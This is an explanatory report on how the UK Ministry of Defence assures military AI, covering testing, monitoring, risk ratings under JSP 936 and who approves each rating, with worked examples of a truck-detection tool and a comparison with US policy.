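# Testing and monitoring of military AI in the UK Ministry of Defence

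## What AI assurance means in defence and who carries it out

AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in its intended use, and organising that evidence so that a responsible person can decide whether to rely on the system. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), like other defence ministries, does some of this work itself and buys the rest from suppliers such as Advai, a British company that tests AI systems. Carruthers (2024) discussed the methods Advai had listed with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in *A Look at Advai’s Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI*, written for the company. Carruthers recalled that the MOD was once the only organisation interested in such tools, and called it "understandably risk-averse when it comes to any kind of automated system", whether the system served intelligence or operations.

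This is a supplier's description of its customer, in an article that ends by offering the supplier's services. It may still be true, but it needs checking against what the Ministry does: who has to approve a system, how thoroughly it is tested, who monitors it afterwards and what the contracts require.

### The basic terms

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's scientific arm, explained the vocabulary of assurance for non-specialists in a short guide, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021). The MOD's 2025 progress report on responsible AI, *Laying the Groundwork*, still referred readers to it. The guide describes assurance as a compelling case that a system or algorithm deserves trust. Engineers call this an assurance case or a safety case, and it sets out evidence, often from several parties, as a logical argument. It is not a guarantee,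 and it should include unfavourable findings, because a team that has tried to make a system misbehave and found no faults has probably not tried hard enough.

Dstl wants such a case because, without one, a force may use a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, after the chance to benefit has gone. This bears on Carruthers's remark, because an organisation in a hurry to field AI needs assurance as much as a cautious one does. The MOD's early interest in testing tools is therefore weak evidence that it is averse to risk.

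Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) supply most of the evidence. A test checks one function against a pass or fail criterion. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the user's needs. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the specification described those needs poorly.

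With conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it. They can't do this with machine learning, because developers train a system to recognise a truck, for example, by supplying thousands of labelled pictures rather than writing rules. Much of the requirement is expressed only imprecisely, through the data. Assessors therefore learn little from reading the code and have to rely more on TEVV.

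Any claim about performance holds only for certain conditions. Dstl used the term "operational domain" for the inputs an algorithm is expected to receive in use, and also referred to a system's "intended operating environment". The MOD's current term is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system has been designed and shown to work. The term appears throughout the MOD's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936 (for Joint Service Publication). The directive says that nobody should expect AI to be reliable outside its ODD or assume that error-free behaviour can be promised inside it.

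Monitoring is the part of assurance that continues after a system enters service. Project teams have to check both whether the surroundings still fall within the operational design domain (ODD) and whether the system still performs well enough, since performance may decline in conditions that look unchanged.

### One tool from requirement to retirement

Suppose an Army intelligence unit wants software that marks military trucks in pictures from a small surveillance drone, so that its analysts do not have to look at every frame. The tool would go through planning, development, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning, the stages set out in *Principles into Practice*, a training aid on the ethics of military AI.

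Assurance begins at the planning stage. The unit states what it wants the system to find, from what height, in what terrain and weather, and how many misses it can accept. If it chooses northern Europe, in daylight, between May and October, for example, those conditions become the draft operational design domain (ODD). Somebody also has to ask whether AI is the right solution, take legal advice, and rate the risk, since the rating determines how senior the approver must be.

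During development, the supplier trains a model on labelled pictures. The UK Ministry of Defence requires three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one for the developers to decide when to stop training, and one that a separate team keeps for verification. Dstl compares reusing the training data for testing to giving a student the exam paper with the answers. The verification team runs its unseen pictures through the tool, including some at the edges of the ODD and some outside it, and checks the results against the specification.

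The tool passes verification because it meets its specification, which set a limit on misses but none on false alarms. When analysts then try it on an exercise, it marks nearly every truck, but also so many tractors that they stop looking at the marks. Validation has revealed a problem that verification could not, and the supplier resumes work on the tool.

At deployment, the model moves from the supplier's computers to the hardware the unit will use in the field, which may store numbers less precisely to save memory. Earlier test results may not hold there, so the team has to analyse the differences and retest where they matter. Responsibility also passes from the organisation that acquired the tool to the one that will use it, where the senior officer has to understand and accept the risk.

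When the first snow falls in November, the software has not changed, but the tool is outside its ODD, which ended in October. A unit that is monitoring conditions should notice this before the miss rate rises. It can stop using the tool for the winter or ask for a version trained on snow. If it chooses the new version, the team has to test the old abilities as well as the new one, because retraining can make a model lose what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The work therefore returns from monitoring to verification. The Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners, which Whittaker summarised for suppliers in *AI and Defence*, presents assurance as a cycle of this kind, with continuous review of risks and benefits.

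Assurance still applies to the model after the drone goes out of service and the unit retires the tool. If another unit wants the model for a different aircraft, JSP 936 requires whoever owns the risk there to learn the model's assumptions, its known weaknesses and the ODD it was designed for before using it. If the training images were secret, the model remains at least as highly classified.

### Intelligence systems and operational systems

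The truck detector is an intelligence system, meaning one that sorts, detects or summarises information for analysts. An operational system plans, recommends or carries out military activity. The MOD's own directive divides AI differently, into robotic systems, which move about in the world, and digital systems, which take in data and put out information. The two divisions overlap only in part, and an entirely digital system can also be operational. One example is the planning software that soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out in Estonia in May 2021, which processed data on terrain and surroundings. The MOD's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) described this as the first use of AI on a British Army operation.

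For testing and monitoring, the more useful questions are what an error does and how soon anyone learns of it. When the truck detector misses a convoy, the analyst sees no mark on the screen, reports an empty road, and may find out days later from another source, or never. False alarms are easier to catch because the analyst looks at the marked frame and sees a tractor. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says that faults in digital systems may be subtler because the output is usually not physical, and that a language model's believable but wrong answer can lead its reader into a bad decision. When an uncrewed vehicle turns the wrong way, the error is visible at once, but the vehicle may already have hit someone.

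*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes two recent cases that show how much the two patterns can differ. In the Iran war, a US strike hit a school, allegedly on the basis of out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it did not catch the mistake. If those reports are right, the fault was present before the strike and there was time to find it. In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Whatever led the drone to those people, its design gave operators no opportunity to stop it.

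The school strike also shows how an intelligence error becomes an operational one. If a commander began to use the truck detector's marks as a target list, without an analyst checking them, the same software errors could lead to strikes on the wrong targets. Evidence gathered to support the detector's use by analysts would not justify using it to select targets.

### Who does the work

The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in its strategy that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", and several bodies share the work. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) carries out and commissions research, including on how AI fails. The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), whose purpose was to find and fund "exploitable innovation", paid outside companies to develop new technology until it closed in February 2026. Its work passed to a larger body, as UK Defence Innovation announced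 in *A new era for Defence Innovation*. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) is the focal point for technical questions and develops the central assurance guidance. It has also worked with Advai on the AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing suppliers' models. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy, including on ethics.

Each Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) answers for the responsible use of AI in one part of defence and submits a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. By October 2025, seventeen organisations had nominated a RAISO, including the Royal Navy, the Army, Dstl and the UK Hydrographic Office.

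RAISOs make sure that someone is assigned to test AI systems and that problems can be escalated, but they "do not act as developers, testers, or certifiers of AI systems", according to the UK Ministry of Defence. The team building or buying the system, its supplier and any outside tester they bring in do most of the testing. If the supplier's evidence is inadequate, the MOD team may have to arrange extra assurance.

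### From research funding to a directive

Advai says it was founded in 2020 (Advai, 2023), and DASA began funding its research that year. The first projects developed ways to attack and defend systems that interpret images and text, according to DASA's April 2025 case study, *Breaking AI to Make it Better*. Advai then worked with Dstl on printed patterns that hide objects from image recognition.

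The case study supports Carruthers's claim that public money reached Advai before the boom in generative AI made AI safety a popular line of business. But there is only the company's word that the MOD was the only interested customer, and DASA also had an interest in publicising a success. The funding is also weak evidence of caution in the field. DASA existed to back inventions, and much of what it bought from Advai was a way of breaking AI, which a force can use on an enemy's drones as easily as on its own.

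Policy came two years later, in June 2022, when the MOD published its AI strategy. The strategy aimed to make defence "AI ready", adopt AI at pace and scale, strengthen the British defence AI industry, and influence how AI develops worldwide. The MOD's companion paper, *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022), promised rigorous testing and set out five ethical principles. Human-centricity requires the MOD to assess a system's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. Responsibility means that identifiable humans answer for outcomes and have defined means of control. Understanding requires the people concerned to understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role. Bias and harm mitigation requires those in charge to act against unintended bias and harm before they occur. Reliability requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

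The word "demonstrably" creates work for testers. Understanding also depends on them, because an operator who has never been shown where a tool fails has little reason to doubt it.

The UK Ministry of Defence does not seem risk-averse in the strategy itself, where it said that it must become an enterprise "prepared to tolerate increased risk" and able to develop, test and deploy algorithms faster than its adversaries. The passage is about culture and software development, so the Ministry seems to have wanted more tolerance for failed experiments, which is compatible with being strict about weapons. Still, the passage suggests that Carruthers's phrase "any kind of automated system" is too broad.

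JSP 936 followed in November 2024 and turned the principles into requirements for every MOD project that includes AI. A year later the Ministry judged its own implementation to be "at a formative stage". Since then the pressure for speed has grown. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff and three senior officials issued an open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, asking staff to be bold and to move "away from scepticism and occasional use of AI". They also announced a taskforce to speed up delivery, whose work covers both kinds of system, from rapid intelligence processing to swarms of uncrewed vehicles.

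The same letter says the MOD will explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, assurance capabilities that can "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". These would greatly help a buyer choose among models that change every few months. But the plan is hard to reconcile with Dstl's account, in which test results give confidence mainly in one combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and a change to any of them requires another round of testing.

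## Why defence hesitates to rely on automated outputs

JSP 936 gives several technical reasons why a model that has passed its tests can still surprise its users. Most of them would matter just as much to a bank or a hospital. A defence ministry also has opponents who want its systems to fail, and officers and ministers who answer for what those systems do.

Defence is willing to rely on some automation. In March 2024 James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, told MPs about Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming munitions automatically. According to the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), he considered the human involvement sufficient because people switch the gun on and set the parameters that determine what it fires at. Engineers can read and check such parameters, unlike behaviour that a model has learned from data.

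### What testers cannot trace or explain

Engineers normally break a requirement into levels. For the truck detector, the top level might be "help analysts find military vehicles". The next level is what the software must do, such as marking trucks that stand partly under trees, and the one below that is how it will do so. The UK Ministry of Defence says that in machine learning, the links between these levels often break in both directions at the "how" level. Nobody can point to the part of the model that deals with trucks under trees. Nobody can say which requirements a given group of the model's numbers serves either, so it is hard to predict what else will change when the supplier retrains the model.

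Instead, the Ministry asks teams to show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. It accepts that this leaves more risk. For systems with a risk rating of major or above, it therefore wants teams to record their argument for choosing AI over an established technology.

A designer may understand exactly how a network learned and still be unable to say why it marked one particular frame. The Ministry's response is to judge systems by their results: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." This is reasonable for the officer deciding whether to buy the truck detector, who cares about thousands of frames. It is less useful to an analyst who must decide whether to report a convoy from one mark on one frame, because an average error rate does not show whether that mark is wrong. The directive also calls for models to give measures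 of uncertainty that their users can understand, but these help the analyst only if the model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies.

### Scarce data and deliberate opponents

JSP 936 discusses "sparse or missing data" in general terms. The shortage is likely to be worst for enemy equipment, which adversaries have little reason to show to British developers. Paul Lincoln, then second permanent secretary, told the Defence Sub-Committee that the Ministry was providing developers with more than 60 datasets, amounting to a petabyte. Even that much data may include only a handful of pictures of a new enemy vehicle, and fewer of one hidden under netting and mud. Developers can add artificial pictures, but a model may respond to features that a person would not notice, so a picture that looks right to its maker may teach the model the wrong thing.

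Real wartime data are therefore valuable. Cole and Wilkinson report that in August 2026 the UK became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, under an agreement that lets it train military AI on battlefield data. This should help with Russian equipment in Ukrainian conditions, at least for a while. The Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) quotes evidence from Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, that a drone has only a few weeks on the battlefield before the other side learns to defeat it. Training images of drones and vehicles may become outdated almost as fast.

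Opponents also make test statistics less reliable. An error rate from a test sample predicts errors in use only if the inputs in use resemble the sample. If the truck detector errs on 6% of test pictures, and an enemy discovers that a certain pattern of netting over the cab causes those errors, the enemy will put that netting on every truck, and the detector may then miss nearly all of them. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires teams buying civilian systems to identify how military conditions differ from those the designers had in mind, and to pay particular attention to malign action by an adversary. An opponent may also plant examples in the training data that make the model fail later.

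### Assurance risk

The Ministry uses "assurance risk" to mean risk in the assurance process itself. Its typical sources are imprecise requirements, weak traceability, excessive complexity, unpredictable individual outputs and behaviour that adapts over time. The ordinary risk with the truck detector is that it misses a convoy, while the assurance risk is that the testers have wrongly estimated how often it does so or cannot estimate this reliably.

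Two detectors can work equally well, yet test results may justify relying on one much more than the other. The verification team might have tested one as a fixed model across its whole operational design domain (ODD), while the other might keep learning from its users' corrections, so that last month's tests apply only to an earlier version.

The Ministry says these problems will present too much risk in some applications, where "AI must not be adopted". In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory rule and "should" marks good practice. The rule can exclude an effective tool because nobody could show that it would work well. Where the risk is tolerable, the team still has to do assurance in proportion to the harm that wrong outputs could cause.

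The Ministry's directive prohibits reliance on weak evidence, but how strict this is in practice depends on judgement. The directive sets no numerical limit and names no application that would exceed one, so whoever must approve the system at its level of risk decides. Teams may also adapt requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the additional risk, and the cover note describes much of the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state". The prohibition does not rule out any class of system, and the Ministry thinks that most ideas for military AI can be delivered responsibly in some form.

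The Ministry does not demand perfection from AI. Where AI replaces people or older technology, a team may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. In the directive's example, route-planning software should fail no more often than the human planner did. The directive also warns that refusing to tolerate any individual wrong output could unnecessarily lose the benefits of AI.

### Accountability and blame

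The UK Ministry of Defence holds people, as "unique moral agents", accountable for whatever the software does. The operator shares this accountability with others, who answer for their own contributions, such as the correctness of the training data, and with a senior officer, who accepts the risk of use. Somebody therefore has to take responsibility for outputs that may be impossible to explain individually.

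Relying on automated outputs can have legal consequences. Cole and Wilkinson write that a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US strike on the Iranian school was a potential war crime. If an algorithm did pick the target, investigators will still look for the people who relied on it.

Defence is most reluctant to rely on AI for lethal uses. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, told the Defence Sub-Committee that in decisions to kill "you want to have human involvement quite close to that decision". Lincoln added that the Ministry was not using AI in nuclear weapons systems. When asked which equipment programmes would not benefit from AI, Copinger-Symes could think of few beyond the nuclear one.

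Ministers, in turn, answer to Parliament. JSP 936 requires senior leaders to keep evidence of their decisions on AI risk, which allows ministers to assure Parliament that defence uses AI safely. In February 2024 the Defence Secretary presented the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, a reply to the committee's report *Proceed with Caution*.

Ministers also inherit the reputation of their predecessors' failed programmes. Cartlidge recalled that when he became procurement minister, colleagues congratulated him and then added, "And you have Ajax", meaning the Army's troubled armoured vehicle programme. Ministers don't inherit a similar reputation when their predecessors failed to buy a useful tool, because nobody can identify what it would have found. Simona Soare, a defence researcher at Lancaster University, told MPs that UK defence tries to avoid "regret",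 meaning purchases that go wrong, but should recognise that delays caused by excessive caution also reduce military capability. The Defence Committee repeated the point in its report. Soare's view fits these incentives, though it is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

People who fear blame may keep quiet about faults, so that fear does not reliably make programmes safer. Sir Jeremy Quin, a former procurement minister, reminded Cartlidge that the recommendations of an earlier inquiry had been in place "on paper" during the Ajax programme. He said that having a route for raising concerns was different from having the confidence to use it.

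### Three attitudes to the same tool

People use "risk-averse" to describe at least three attitudes: disliking variable outcomes, disliking unknown odds, and wanting to avoid blame.

Suppose the unit's analysts misjudge 10% of frames. The truck detector's estimated error rate is 6%, but this estimate is based on two errors in a test of 33 pictures. With so small a test, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to about 20%. Over 1,000 frames, the analysts would make about 100 errors and the tool would make between about 20 and 200.

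A commander who wants the fewest errors on average must assign a probability to each possible error rate. If the tool has a 35% chance of a 2% error rate, a 55% chance of a 6% rate and a 10% chance of a 20% rate, the expected number of errors per 1,000 cases is 0.35 × 20 + 0.55 × 60 + 0.10 × 200 = 60. This is fewer than the 100 expected without the tool, so the commander uses it.

Economists use "risk aversion" for the dislike of variable outcomes. A risk-averse commander would prefer a steady 100 errors to a gamble that averages 100, but the tool averages only 60. If harm rises with the square of the number of errors, so that 200 errors are four times as bad as 100, the tool is still clearly better. If harm rises with the cube, so that 200 errors are eight times as bad, the tool is slightly better. Only a commander with an even stronger dislike of bad outcomes would refuse it.

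Dislike of unknown odds is different, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961. In his example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people choose the first urn when drawing red wins a prize, and choose it again when drawing black wins the same prize. No belief about the second urn justifies both choices, because if its chance of red is below half, its chance of black must be above half.

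A commander who thinks this way will correctly object that the weights of 35%, 55% and 10% did not come from the test. One cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst plausible error rate, which is 20% for the tool and 10% for the analysts. Under this rule, the commander rejects the tool.

The commander who fears blame counts only the errors that others can trace to the decision to adopt the tool. If the tool misses a convoy, an inquiry will ask who approved the tool, whereas people accept an analyst's miss as a misfortune of intelligence work. This commander also refuses the tool, and would still refuse it if a huge test established that its error rate was exactly 6%, because 60 traceable errors are worse for this commander than none. The other two commanders would accept the tool after such a test, so offering a well-tested tool is a good way to find out whether a refusal comes from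 fear of blame.

Further testing has a different value for each of them. For the commander who counts average errors, a perfect test changes the decision only in the one case in ten where the tool is bad. It then prevents 100 errors per 1,000 frames, an average of 10 across all cases. But the analysts go on making 100 errors per 1,000 frames while the unit waits for the result. If the wait takes up a fraction *w* of the tool's working life, the unit can expect 100*w* + 50(1 − *w*) errors per 1,000 frames, against 60 if it starts using the tool at once. Waiting therefore reduces errors only when *w* is below one fifth, or about ten weeks for a tool that will last a year. Using the tool while testing continues would be better still.

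Testing is more useful to the commander who dislikes unknown odds, because it can lead them to accept a system they would otherwise refuse. If a larger test finds 15 errors in 250 pictures, the plausible range for the error rate narrows to between 3.7% and 9.7%, and even the top of that range is below the analysts' error rate. With the weights above, a perfect test would cut this commander's expected errors from 100 to 50 per 1,000 frames, five times the benefit to the first commander.

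A commander who wants to avoid blame benefits from any test report that moves responsibility to the tester, whatever its quality. A thorough test that finds faults is a liability, because it proves that the commander knew about them. But if superiors begin to punish slowness, as staff might infer from the June 2026 letter urging them to be bold, the safest career choice for the same commander may be to adopt the tool on the evidence of 33 pictures.

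The Ministry's written policy comes closest to treating uncertainty about how often a tool fails as the reason for caution. It requires teams to demonstrate performance to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, so higher stakes call for stronger evidence. A small test might be enough for software that sorts old photographs, but hardly for software whose outputs could lead to a strike. The policy gives no reason to reject a well-tested tool that outperforms the people it replaces, so a project that rejected one would probably be acting out of fear of blame.

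### The case for moving faster

In the example, the analysts had time to look at every frame, but in a war they may not. If they can check only half the frames, and each unseen frame counts as an error, their error rate is 55%, which is higher than even the detector's worst plausible rate of 20%.

Witnesses at an earlier hearing, in February 2024, made a similar argument about whole countries. James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe said that Israel, Estonia and Finland have a very different culture of understanding risk because they face clear existential threats (Defence Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024). Soare added that Ukraine had learned quickly because it had to, and that the UK was not under quite the same pressure. Their evidence supports the view that the right amount of caution depends on the alternative to using a system, but it does not show that a country at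 peace should accept the same error rates as one fighting for survival.

The Defence Committee took over the sub-committee's inquiry after the 2024 election. In January 2025 it concluded that the Ministry spoke of AI as transformative but treated it as "a novelty or a niche interest". It wanted the department to be more open to experimentation and risk, and complained that JSP 936 had detailed guidance on managing risk but "little mention of pace". It also recorded Black's view that defence has good safety and political reasons to be more cautious than the software industry.

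The Committee made a good case that adoption had been slow and that delay does military harm. It had much weaker evidence that doubts about AI outputs caused the delay. Many of the obstacles it described were separate from those doubts: a secure cloud service that missed its target date, vague signals to industry about what the Ministry wanted, over-detailed specifications and slow purchasing. Several witnesses worked for companies that sell AI to armed forces, including Palantir, Anduril and Faculty. The Committee also chose not to examine whether AI could be used safely and reliably, because a Lords committee had just done so. The Committee's report therefore can't show how much testing the Ministry could safely give up.

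The Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, also made greater use of autonomy and AI an immediate priority for the forces. Its terms of reference had covered the "rapid and consistent application of Digital Age technologies". That priority does not settle how well any particular tool must perform before the forces rely on it.

On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that told senior leaders "the risks of not moving fast enough" were greater than those of "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, a term AI researchers generally use for the match between what a system pursues and what its makers intend. He ordered officials to get the newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements.

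Hegseth also wanted to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as an obstacle, though he may have meant to remove obstacles to testing. The strategy fits a wider view in the department. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically made too little use of AI.

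The memorandum sets out American policy but gives no figures for either risk, so it is not evidence of how the risks compare. The policy can still be sensible in some cases. By the earlier arithmetic, a 30-day wait is about right for a model that will be replaced after five months. That result assumes that the tool has a 10% chance of being bad and that a bad tool makes only twice as many errors as the analysts. If one error could destroy a school, a longer wait would be easy to justify. Cole and Wilkinson argue that without guardrails such as mandatory testing, rapid British investment in military AI may undermine the security it is meant to provide.

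Part of Hegseth's answer is to learn in the field, with feedback from operators "within days not years". Cartlidge offered some British support for this when he told MPs about a small UK company that used reports from Ukraine to improve its drones and return them to the front within days. The method suits drones because an operator can see when one fails to reach its target. It suits the truck detector much less well, because when the detector misses a truck it leaves the frame unmarked, and the analyst sees no failure to report.

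## How a risk rating decides who must approve a system

Under JSP 936, which sets no fixed limit on acceptable risk, each project team rates the risk of its system, and the rating determines how senior the approver must be. The Army could probably approve the truck detector on its own, while a system that chose targets might need a minister's approval. Teams have to produce their first rating at the start of a project, when they have the least evidence.

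### Which systems need a rating

The directive covers AI that the Ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need. The Ministry's examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures, tools that suggest courses of action, and language models used in human resources. The truck detector is therefore in scope, and so is a chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about leave. The rules apply to research as well as equipment, from the moment someone first sees a possible use for AI. Older AI that is still running should meet them as far as possible.

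Public search engines and predictive text on phones are out of scope. Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are also out of scope if the material they help produce carries little risk. Users still have to check the output.

Somebody has to judge that the material carries little risk, but there is no formal step for doing so. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported, based on a freedom of information request, that the Ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. A paper advising ministers on which weapon to buy could therefore contain a chatbot's mistake without anyone having rated the risk. JSP 936 requires staff to label documents that AI helped to produce, and the directive itself carries a note that AI helped with its cover page and foreword. But it is unclear whether the rule applies when the tool is outside the directive's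 scope, and without central records the Ministry can't easily check how many people follow it.

### From assessment to approval

For a system in scope, the team assesses ethical risk at the start, and again whenever a material change in scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. The team must identify everyone the system might affect, including civilians and the targets of military action. Ethical risk here includes the risk of physical injury, psychological harm and discrimination.

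The Ministry treats these harms as distinct from a weapon's intended military effect. An armed drone is meant to destroy enemy targets, so destroying them is not counted as one of these harms, and a lethal system can in principle receive a low rating. The team assesses the wider harm, such as the deaths of bystanders, and should show that the benefit of using AI outweighs it.

The team scores each risk by its impact (how bad the outcome would be) and its likelihood, then gives the use an overall rating. Because the rating applies to the use and not the software, the same detector needs a new rating if another unit wants it for a different job.

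| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate | The top-level organisation running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |
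| Minor | The top-level organisation running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The five ratings lead to only three levels of approval, so the most important boundaries are between moderate and major and between major and severe. A cheap project can need approval from a central committee or a minister on ethical grounds, even if its cost alone would not require it.

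The published directive shows who must approve a severe risk, but it leaves out the scale for scoring impact and likelihood, which the Ministry reserved for Part 2, its guidance volume. Without that scale, readers can't tell what makes a risk severe. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for users of a set of AI ethics cards made in collaboration with Dstl, lists a Part 2 risk assessment toolkit but says it is not available to the general public. Suppliers can ask their contacts in the Ministry for access.

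The Ministry also gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", the military term for physical force such as gunfire, and to AI in novel or contentious applications. Teams must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, and notify the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear from the wording whether this condition applies to lethal uses or only to other projects. If it applies to lethal uses, a team that rates its armed system as moderate risk does not have to refer it to anyone outside its own organisation. In 2025 the Ministry wrote that novel, contentious or higher-risk applications "may" require consideration or sign-off at very senior levels, which did not settle the point.

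### When the controls work and when they don't

The level of approval depends on the residual risk, which the Ministry defines as the severity of a risk if the controls are in place and working as intended. It rejected two alternatives, inherent risk (the risk before any controls) and target risk (the level the project hopes to reach).

There are good reasons to rate the risk that remains after controls. Almost any weapon is extremely dangerous if one ignores the training of its users and the rules for firing it, so ratings based on inherent risk would send most weapons to ministers. Teams would also get no credit for adding controls. The weakness is that whoever rates the system has to assume the controls work. When the team makes its first rating, nobody has tested them, and some may not exist yet.

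Suppose the Army wants to use the truck detector to propose targets for artillery. Until now its marks have only helped analysts find vehicles. The new use is a material change in scope, so the team has to assess the risk again. The team expects the detector to propose 100 vehicles in a month of fighting, four of which will be civilian. As controls, an analyst examines every picture, and a second source, such as intercepted radio signals, has to confirm that the vehicle is military.

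The team expects the analyst to reject 95% of the civilian vehicles and the second check to reject 90%. If the two checks err independently, the expected number of civilian vehicles hit is 4 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.02 a month, or about one every four years. The Ministry's scale is not public, so suppose that a harm this grave is rated moderate if it is expected less than once every three years, severe if it is expected at least once a year, and major if it falls in between. The strike system is then a moderate risk, and the Army can approve it.

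Suppose the team was too optimistic. After weeks of long shifts, the analysts trust the marks and reject only half of the civilian vehicles. Military radios are transmitting all over the area, so the second check also rejects only half. The expected number of civilian vehicles that pass both checks is now 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 a month, fifty times the original estimate. With the same software and the same scale, the risk is now severe, so the Second Permanent Secretary or a minister should decide whether to approve the system. Neither will see the case, because the team has already rated the system as moderate and obtained the Army's approval.

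A smaller failure of the controls can also change who must approve the system. If the analysts reject 90% of civilian vehicles instead of 95%, the expected number doubles to one every 25 months, which makes the risk major, so a central committee should decide. A trial in which analysts failed to reject five of 100 civilian vehicles would be compatible with either rejection rate.

The estimate can also be wrong when each control performs as the team expected. Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that a vehicle that fools the analyst is no more likely than any other to fool the second check. A civilian lorry travelling with an army convoy might well fool both, since it looks military and has military radios around it. If the second check stops none of the vehicles that get past the analyst, the expected number is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 a month, or one every five months. The risk is again severe,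 and the team would not discover this by testing each control separately.

One remedy would be to rate such a system twice at the outset, once using expected figures for any untested controls and once using pessimistic figures. The higher rating would determine the approver until tests justified the lower one. This would take up senior officials' time, but only for systems whose rating depends heavily on unproven controls. Software that sorts old photographs, for example, would probably get the same rating both times.

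The directive already offers some protection by requiring senior leaders to keep evidence for their risk decisions, supported by advice from qualified people, and teams to manage risk throughout a system's life. A conscientious team would raise its rating after a trial in which analysts rejected only half of the civilian vehicles. But the rule that specifically requires a new ethical assessment refers to changes in scope or outputs, and a disappointing trial may involve neither. The team also has a reason not to examine the risk too closely, because a higher rating moves the decision outside its organisation and will probably delay the project.

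A rating can be right for one use of a system but miss the system's effect on later decisions. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), participants in a meeting of the Ministry's outside advisers warned that AI used in the steps before targeting can have "'invisible' but significant influence" on what follows. If the truck detector's marks feed into the Digital Targeting Web, the planned network linking sensors to weapons, a commander may see a target without knowing that a tool approved only for analysts first found it. One suggestion was to track where AI systems had informed smaller decisions and how people had checked them.

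The United States decides which systems need senior review by the type of weapon rather than by a score. Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, required three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part both times. Some systems were exempt, such as supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming fire, and the deputy secretary could waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Developers could not avoid the review by predicting that their controls would make the risk small, and the review before fielding came when test results should have been available. But the review covered only weapons, so software like the truck detector, whose marks a person checks, would not have needed it. The British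 ratings apply to both weapons and such software. The American review may have become easier to avoid since January 2026, when Hegseth gave a board the power to waive non-statutory requirements.

### Halting a system and reporting each year

Even after a system has been approved, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to halt its development or deployment when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring or there is a catastrophic risk. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable limits, its users must take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it. They must do so "in a safe manner", since suddenly switching off a system that protects a ship could be worse than leaving it on.

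This duty could correct a rating that was too low, but only after somebody noticed the harm. In the artillery example, the wrecked vehicles would be in enemy territory, and the Army might take months to learn that some were civilian. The published directive also doesn't name the person who must order a halt.

Each organisation's executive board sends a yearly assurance statement to the Second Permanent Secretary. For this purpose, those in charge of "medium or high risk" projects must tell the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) about them. The five ratings do not include "medium" or "high". Most teams will presumably read "medium" as "moderate", but a team that reads it as "major" might not tell the RAISO about a system like the one in the example.

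When the AI comes from abroad, RAISOs must also satisfy themselves, through their local delegates, that it meets British policy. This includes providing a statement of AI ethics assurance. That could be difficult with an ally's secret system, because the British may have to rely on the ally's description of its own tests.

### The documents that teams work from

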